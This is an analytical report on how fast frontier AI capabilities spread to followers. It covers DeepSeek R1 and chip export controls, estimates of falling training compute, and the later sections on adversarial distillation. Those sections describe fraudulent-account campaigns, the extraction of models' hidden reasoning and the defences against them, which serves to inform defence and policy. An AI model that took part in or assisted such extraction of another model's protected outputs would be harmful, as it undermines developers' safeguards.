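R1 did little to undermine the claim that there are few frontier developers. DeepSeek was new, but it had thousands of advanced chips and the backing of a hedge fund, and very few start-ups have either. But many laboratories could afford to attempt the second stage of training, since it cost $294,000 and both V3's weights and the method have been published.

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so no American rule on developers could make it test R1 or keep the weights private. The US government's leverage was over chips, and it had been slow to use it. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the export limits of October 2022, and the government didn't ban its sale to China until October 2023.

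DeepSeek could change the hazard through the way it trained R1, but after 20 January it controlled only its own service.

After R1's release, the condition that nobody else can supply the same capability clearly no longer held. Anyone could get roughly o1's skill in mathematics or coding without OpenAI's permission. If that skill had been dangerous, rules on American developers would have given an adaptation window of a little over four months, counted from the release of o1-preview. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but that gained it no more time than this.

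### Did computing power still protect the leaders?

Some people took R1 to mean that a few frontier developers are not a durable regulatory chokepoint. AEI's *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025) argued that the release challenged the assumption that advanced AI needs massive computing power only well-funded Western companies have. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently.

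Amodei, by contrast, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that R1 made chip controls more important. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He saw DeepSeek's savings as part of the continuing trend toward more efficient training. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. As CEO of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, he had an obvious interest in this view.

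Heim and Huang explain that cheaper training can have both an "access effect", which lets smaller companies reach a given capability with less compute, and a "performance effect", which lets companies with more compute build something better. They also thought it was too early to say that chip controls had failed, because Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled before the strict rules began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was "the embargo on high-end chips", never money.

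RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary that Heim co-wrote for The Wire China, considers what would have happened if the H800 had been banned earlier. DeepSeek would have had to use H20 chips, and the H800 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance. On that ratio alone, V3's pre-training would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, or nearly 14,000 chips instead of 2,048 to finish in the same time. The real delay might have been shorter, because V3's chips spent much of their time waiting for data. An earlier ban would have made V3 harder to train but not impossible.

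Almost two years later, Heim and Huang's account fits events best. Ten months after R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about as much compute and scored six points higher on Epoch AI's index, an example of the access effect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, scored nine points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking. The leaders also kept increasing their spending on compute, which would make little sense if compute no longer gave them an advantage.

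Amodei was right that the leaders would move ahead again, but competition has thinned out more slowly than he expected. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models, and predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Several Chinese companies have continued to release them, usually some months behind the best closed models. His argument about chips has more support now, since Moonshot and Z.ai reportedly expect delays under the November 2026 rule on overseas computing. The earlier controls left Chinese developers free to rent chips abroad, so those controls were never tested in the way Amodei and Heim had in mind.

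### Were rules on developers aimed at the wrong target?

Ball also supported chip controls, but he doubted that governments could confine a method to a few companies. He thought the training behind o1 was fairly simple, and wrote that "discovery can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". He criticised proposals to let the American government ban the release of powerful open-weight models, including the ENFORCE Act, a bill that nearly passed in 2024. Such a ban would have stopped Meta, then the only American company releasing open-weight frontier models, but DeepSeek would still have been free to publish R1.

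Ball was even more worried about state laws, especially bills against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought would burden AI developers and business users with paperwork. That complaint has little to do with the frontier rules California and New York later passed, which deal with catastrophic risks. Ball also didn't reject all regulation of developers. The company-wide rules he and Ramakrishnan proposed later in 2025 would at least avoid relying on compute, which R1 had shown to be an unreliable measure.

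Ball wrote that the benefits of open weights would outweigh the risks until models became capable of truly dangerous uses. In 2026, Kimi K3 completed one attack on an undefended simulated network. That doesn't prove that models have reached that point, but Ball's reassurance about R1 no longer applies to the best open-weight models.

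## How fast does the cost of a given capability fall?

DeepSeek matched o1 cheaply partly because better methods had reduced the compute required. If such savings continue, smaller companies, including ones that no frontier law covers, will soon be able to afford to train models that only the richest companies can train today. Recent evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls roughly tenfold a year, but the rate could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold.

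Three things are falling at different speeds: the price of each computing operation, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level (because methods and data are improving), and the cost of running a model at that level. Chip prices and training methods together determine who can train a dangerous model, while running costs affect who can use one that somebody else has trained.

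Chip prices are the easiest part of this cost to track. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, an increase of about 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 1.5-fold a year over six decades.

Training costs have fallen faster than that because methods improved too. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training a model to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

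### Access and performance effects

Heim and Huang's explanation of R1 used two ideas from the paper by Pilz and colleagues, the access effect and the performance effect. The paper treats training as two conversions. A developer turns an investment i into an amount of compute, f<sub>h</sub>(i), which depends on the price of hardware. It then turns that compute into a model with performance p, which depends on its methods:

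p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Better chips or methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let a developer reach a higher level of performance with the same spending (the performance effect).

Suppose that a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train, that training costs fall tenfold a year, and that three developers have budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. Only the richest can afford to train the model now. The second can afford it after a year and the poorest after two. By then, however, the richest can spend its $1 billion on a model that would originally have cost $100 billion, which may have new capabilities that the others can't afford.

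Leading developers' budgets keep growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which widens these developers' advantage. They also keep some of their best methods secret.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Something similar applies to an attacker when a hazard depends on a fixed level of capability, because performance beyond that level adds little.

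Good evidence indicates that both effects occur in language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start.

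Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. The least compute a major developer had used to score 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period, or about sixfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But 15% is a low score, and some of the smallest models may have been specialised for this kind of test, so the larger figure is a poor guide to how quickly a dangerous capability would spread.

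### Estimates of the fall in training compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) provided what was for some time the standard estimate: the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. The study fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It counted only pre-training, so it left out the kind of reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. It also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

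Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability rises with training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Enough data was available for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

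Ho and colleagues' result depends heavily on which model family they used. Llama 2 alone gives an improvement of about fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold. The less extra compute improves models, the more of the progress better methods must explain, so a small change in the estimated benefit of compute changes the result a lot. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. They also excluded models they knew were distilled from others, although followers can use distillation to save compute.

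A higher estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute later developers need each year to match a capability level that earlier ones reached. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the paper took every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. On an average weighted toward the more reliable lines, it fell almost 60-fold.

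MIRI checked this against two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, performed better and took about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to 46-fold over a year. But this is a single pair of models, and MIRI chose both because they were among the most efficient models at release.

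### How much should one trust the 60-fold estimate?

Most lines in MIRI's analysis rest on seven models or fewer, and some on only two or three. One line implies a fall of about 30,000-fold a year, which can't be a real rate of progress. The median, 16-fold, is less sensitive to such outliers, so it summarizes MIRI's results better than 60-fold.

A critic who replied to the post attributed the high rates to two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first company to reach a capability level wastes a lot of compute, the next one looks more efficient than it is. MIRI's author repeated the analysis without either model. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong.

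Other problems are harder to dismiss. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks in the index. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which makes them more expensive to run, so counting only training compute understates their cost.

Still, the two sides made similar near-term predictions. MIRI's author predicted that the compute needed to match the score of the September 2025 model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold within a year. The critic predicted a drop of about 13-fold, but warned that the test would exaggerate real progress. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so it is hard to say who was closer.

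Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter Anson Ho wrote in February 2026, reviews these estimates and finds that their margins of error range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho, who also led the studies that gave threefold and sixfold, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess of about fourfold, made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, whose company has far better data than any outsider.

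These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate of how fast the frontier will advance on a fixed amount of compute should exclude savings that depend on copying a stronger model. But a regulator who wants to know when a follower could reproduce a capability should include them, because a follower will use whatever help it can get. That is a reason to prefer the catch-up estimates here, though the weaknesses of MIRI's data make tenfold a safer working figure than 16-fold or 60-fold.

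### Do small developers get the same savings?

The estimates above mostly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. One comparison was between the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

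Most other improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they added up to less than a tenfold saving. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefits grow with size: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small training runs, better methods may have saved only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the improvement in chips.

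If this pattern holds, algorithmic progress mainly helps developers that are already rich, and old capabilities spread more slowly than the headline rates suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding as conclusive, but adds that developers facing a long-term shortage of compute might invent methods that make better use of small runs. Chinese developers face roughly that kind of shortage.

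The experiments are not conclusive, because none used more than about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the figure for 2023 relies on extrapolating more than ten-thousandfold. They also didn't test better training data or reasoning training, which are probably two of the main sources of recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that work only at large scale.

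"Small" also means something different here than it does to a regulator. At DeepSeek-V3's reported costs, $1 million would pay for about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of pre-training, nearly 50 times the level that Gundlach and colleagues used to represent 2023. Their finding is therefore much less discouraging for a start-up with a million dollars than for a university laboratory.

### How long until a smaller budget is enough?

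A simple formula turns these rates into waiting times. Let C be today's cost of training a model with some capability, g the yearly saving from better methods, and h the yearly saving from better chips. After t years the cost is C divided by (g × h)<sup>t</sup>. It falls to a budget B after:

years = ln(C/B) / ln(g × h)

The table starts from a cost of $100 million, which is about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, and sets h at 1.4.

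| Yearly saving from methods (g) | Source of the rate | Years until $10 million is enough | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The disagreement between researchers matters less than the spread in their estimates suggests. The highest rate in the table is 20 times the lowest, but a hundredfold fall in cost takes only about three times as long at the lowest rate. Ho's full range, from twofold to fiftyfold, gives waits of 4.5 to 1.1 years. A precaution that takes five years to put in place would come too late in all these cases.

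The hardware rate matters even less. Raising h from 1.4 to 1.5 shortens the longest wait in the table from 3.2 years to 3.1. If export controls stopped a developer from getting any better chips, h would be 1, and at g = 10 the wait for a hundredfold fall would grow from 1.7 years to 2. Controls can have a larger effect by limiting how many chips a developer can get, but the formula doesn't cover that because it assumes anyone with the money can buy the compute.

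The formula also understates the difficulty for a newcomer. C is the cost of a successful training run, so it leaves out salaries, failed runs and experiments, which made up most of DeepSeek's spending. The newcomer also needs to know the best methods. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. A developer with average methods could therefore wait at least a year longer than the table suggests.

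The formula can also overestimate the wait. It gives the time until someone can afford to train a model independently, but if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the wait ends that day, whatever training costs. Followers also don't usually need costs to fall a hundredfold. For one with a tenth of the leader's budget, the table gives a wait of about 10 months at g = 10. Measured lags for open-weight models are mostly three to ten months, so the formula is roughly right for well-funded followers, though it may slightly overestimate their wait.

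The greatest uncertainty is whether a rate measured on general benchmarks applies to a particular dangerous skill. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the compute needed to reach a given level of skill in hacking or biology. The compute needed could fall more slowly if developers put less effort into those skills than into mathematics and coding tests. It could also fall faster, since a developer that wanted only one dangerous skill wouldn't need to train a good general-purpose model.

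### Price per token and price per task

Using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to a Stanford estimate cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a fall of more than 280-fold in under two years.

Prices also reflect competition, so they can fall without any gain in efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% between 1 August and early September 2026, while Chinese companies were fighting a price war of their own. Efficiency is very unlikely to have improved that much at both American companies in six weeks.

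The price of a token is also a poor measure of what a task costs, because reasoning models use many more tokens. The newer of MIRI's two Qwen models took one eleventh of the compute to train, but running Artificial Analysis's tests cost about $38 with it, compared with about $3.40 with the older model. The newer model's tokens were 50% more expensive, and it generated seven times as many.

Researchers who measure the cost of completed work find slower falls. *The Price of Progress*, an earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the fall was about 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, when the comparison was limited to open-weight models and the effect of cheaper chips was removed. Erol and colleagues (2025) found that the expected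 cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on the easier of two mathematics tests and only about threefold on the harder one.

For misuse, even the slower rates may not matter much, because running costs are already low. MIRI cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Even $240 would deter few serious attackers. Cost is more of an obstacle when a task takes days of work by many copies of a model, or when most attempts fail.

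### From the frontier to a gaming computer

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that frontier performance takes less than a year to reach hardware that an ordinary person can buy. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used four measures of performance and counted only models with up to about 40 billion weights, since larger ones wouldn't fit on the chip.

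Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. Small models also have less room to store facts, which could matter for tasks that need a lot of specialist knowledge, such as making a biological weapon. The finding is also more than a year old and predates the large jumps in cyber capability of April 2026, which small models may take longer to match.

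A model that runs on a gaming computer is beyond even the limited controls that apply to other open-weight models. Kimi K3 is so large that most users must go through a hosting company, which can cut them off. A person who runs a small model at home needs no host and leaves no record with anyone.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it at home. Qwen3-30B-A3B is small enough to run on a gaming chip, but training it on a single A100 would have taken almost 80 years. People at home can use such models only because a company with far more computing power trained them and gave them away.

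## How much do followers depend on distillation?

The companies that publish cheap, capable models may have built them partly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Developers short of computing power can use this method, and American companies and government agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing so on a huge scale. There is good evidence that distillation happens, but how much it shortens the lag behind frontier developers is much less clear. One expert estimates that the lag could almost double without it.

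### How a student learns from a teacher

The student's developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of prompts, saves the answers and usually throws out the bad ones, for example by checking solutions to mathematics problems. It then fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. The algorithm tries to reduce this quantity:

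loss = −Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the prompt, y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token after reading everything before it. A token the student gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 90% adds 0.11. The developer needs the teacher's answers for this, but not its weights.

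A student model learns most from a teacher's answers when they include the reasoning. If the answer to a problem is 204, a student trained on the answer alone has a single number to imitate. The reasoning gives it hundreds of steps, including wrong turns and how the teacher recovered from them, and training corrects the student at each one. Reinforcement learning provides much less information, because the reward depends only on the final answer. A weak student can also learn from a teacher's solutions to problems that the student would never solve by itself.

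Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. An article in the Hindustan Times reports that American developers now devote more than half their computing resources to it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that obtains the resulting reasoning can skip part of that computation, but it still needs chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much compute the developer has.

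Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can grade answers and write the tasks on which a student trains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

Distillation is old and usually legitimate. *Antidistillation Sampling* traces the idea back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. CNAS (2026) gives several current examples, including Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI, which offers customers tools for distilling its models. The dispute is about developers who copy a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

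### From copying style to copying skill

In 2023 this kind of copying looked like a poor way to catch up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the copies' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the copies picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks common in the training data.

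DeepSeek's small models did much better. One rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to a July 2026 study in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* that the Hindustan Times cites. These are evidently the examples DeepSeek produced while making R1.

Several things had changed since 2023. DeepSeek's examples were mostly long worked solutions rather than ordinary chat, and many were for problems whose answers a computer could check. The students also started from better base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had said would help more than extra imitation data. The test was in mathematics, which was common in the training data, so the result fits the exception they had found.

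The small model still failed more than half the questions, even though DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' full reasoning, so a competitor gets only the final answers and perhaps a summary, unless it finds a way around the protection.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to a student model's hacking skill. Every training run starts from the same pre-trained student. In the baseline, the student learns from what users can normally see, which is the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. OpenAI then tests how much more hacking skill the student gains when it also learns from the exact reasoning. This is a good way to measure what hiding the reasoning protects, but it doesn't isolate a follower's total gain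 from distillation, because the baseline student is distilled too.

OpenAI warns that a model trained on many of another model's harmless answers about coding and cyber defence may learn skills that also work for attacks. So even if a regulator made the first model refuse every request for malware, its ordinary answers might still help someone else build a model that writes it.

### The accusations

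In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, includes the Alibaba accusation in its totals.

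| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

The counts vary too much for a single word to describe all four cases accurately. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its small models, so on this evidence Claude could have supplied only a small part of DeepSeek's training data. MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times that 800,000.

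Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. It also accuses Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. If so, some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were getting answers from Claude. That could make Kimi look better than it is on Moonshot's own service, but not when outsiders run the downloaded weights on their own machines.

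The American government has made the same accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six developers (the four in the table, plus StepFun and Z.ai), calls distillation the "core" of their development, and says the Chinese government probably knows about it.

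The advisory's section on DeepSeek lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in the summer of 2025, months after DeepSeek had published both of its own. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which may explain part of the list, but it can't have used GPT-5 or Grok 4 to train the original R1.

The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. That is possible, and Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026 and had to switch it off for part of that month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could therefore have improved the last stages of Kimi K3's training, but they could hardly have contributed to its pre-training.

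OpenAI makes a narrower accusation. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a core part of this activity but wasn't sure that all the operators were working together. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

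The campaign that OpenAI described was also fairly small. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users around a peak on 24 and 25 July, and some of the requests may have failed. Even if every request had produced a useful example, they would have amounted to 2% of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The peak came more than a week after Kimi K3's release, so these requests could have helped only with a later model.

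### The denials, and what the evidence is worth

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's web pre-training data would have included text written by other companies' models.

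Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is a popular but weak argument that they were distilled from those models, because a model could also learn to do this from conversations that people have posted online. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation for the same reason.

Account records are much better evidence. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, as a developer seeking the best available teacher model would.

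But outsiders can't check these records, because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying logs. SCSP calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified. The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these developers and want tighter controls on them, and the American government is trying to keep its lead over China. Still, it would be surprising if accusations this specific, from two rival companies and three agencies, were all invented. They are much stronger evidence that copying took place than of how much it improved the developers' models.

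Just Security explains that the improvement is so uncertain because outsiders can't easily measure what a given campaign adds to a model, and the benefit probably varies with the skill being copied, the design of the student model and how well the developer combines the copied data with its own. A campaign of twenty million exchanges could be the main source of a good model's abilities or add little to them.

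### Have the new defences worked?

Anthropic and OpenAI can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning better, detecting suspicious patterns across accounts and banning the people responsible. Another approach, studied in *Antidistillation Sampling* and related research, is to change a model's outputs so that they are less useful for training a student model. The advisory recommends something similar for suspected copiers.

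On 12 October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it said its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also began charging for some blocked requests, so that repeated failures cost the attacker money.

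A firm would need ten times as long to collect the same number of messages after a 99% cut as after a 90% cut. If the five firms in Anthropic's September report shared the 180 million messages equally, each collected about 7.2 million a month. Collecting 800,000 would then take a firm about five weeks after a 90% cut and 11 months after a 99% cut, by which time the teacher model would be out of date. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic measured the fall in units of reasoning rather than in messages.

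KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the measurement is Anthropic's own, covers only its own platform and has not been independently audited. Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so a new method that escaped its filters would look like a success. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will last. The Hindustan Times reports that the defences might also cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

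OpenAI reports a still larger improvement in an internal test where automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At those rates, collecting 800,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 1.5 million attempts against the older model and 400 million against the newer one. Human attackers may find methods that the automated ones missed, and the test doesn't cover a student model trained on ordinary answers.

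Copyists can also switch to a less protected teacher model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report in The Information that, after Anthropic tightened its defences, the two developers relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The report relies on anonymous sources, and none of the companies had confirmed it. If it is true, Anthropic's defences mostly moved the problem to OpenAI, and stopping it would require similar protection at every leading developer. Even then, followers could use open-weight teachers. The advisory lists OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled.

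### How much of the lag does it explain?

The Hindustan Times puts the gap between Chinese and American models at three to six months. It reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates the gap could almost double without distillation. On those figures, distillation saves Chinese developers at most another three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan made his estimate.

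Other figures allow a rough check. If distillation cuts a follower's compute severalfold, as Epoch AI thinks it might, and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year anyway, a follower that couldn't distil would have to wait for better methods to provide the same saving. For a saving of s times, the wait is:

months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(10)

A twofold saving is worth about 3.6 months, a threefold saving 5.7 and a fivefold saving 8.4. Khan's estimate is therefore plausible, though it would be too low if distillation saved much more than threefold. Some of that tenfold yearly fall probably comes from distillation itself, which weakens this check. The check also treats compute as a follower's only constraint.

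The experience of two Chinese companies suggests that followers depend on distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. ByteDance is rich by Chinese standards, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Neither case shows how many months a developer loses without distillation.

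Changes in the American lead over China are harder to explain by copying. On SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025 at the latest and those of Alibaba and MiniMax from late 2025, so the lead grew as more developers started copying. It might have grown faster without the copying, but something else must have had a large effect too. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

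R1 also shows that followers can make progress on their own. R1-Zero learned competition mathematics without worked solutions, at a time when OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning. Distillation may still have helped with V3, but the advisory's evidence is too weak to show that copying was the core of DeepSeek's success.

Khan's estimate is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though the true value could be much higher or lower. Distillation probably saves followers a few months, but it doesn't explain how they got within a year of the frontier.

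### If followers need a leader

A follower that depends on distillation can't copy a model until it has access to that model. If a law delayed the release of a dangerous model by six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for the best model to copy. Rules on the leaders could therefore slow companies the rules don't cover. The Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. It suggests that this should make the American government less afraid of slowing down.

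Followers' dependence on distillation strengthens the case for rules on frontier developers, but only to a limited extent. If the leaders paused, followers a few months behind would keep learning from models already on sale and would probably close much of the gap. They could also continue their own reinforcement learning, though more slowly. A distilled model can also beat its teacher at particular tasks. Kimi K3 displaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for website coding, although the advisory names Fable 5 as one of K3's teachers.

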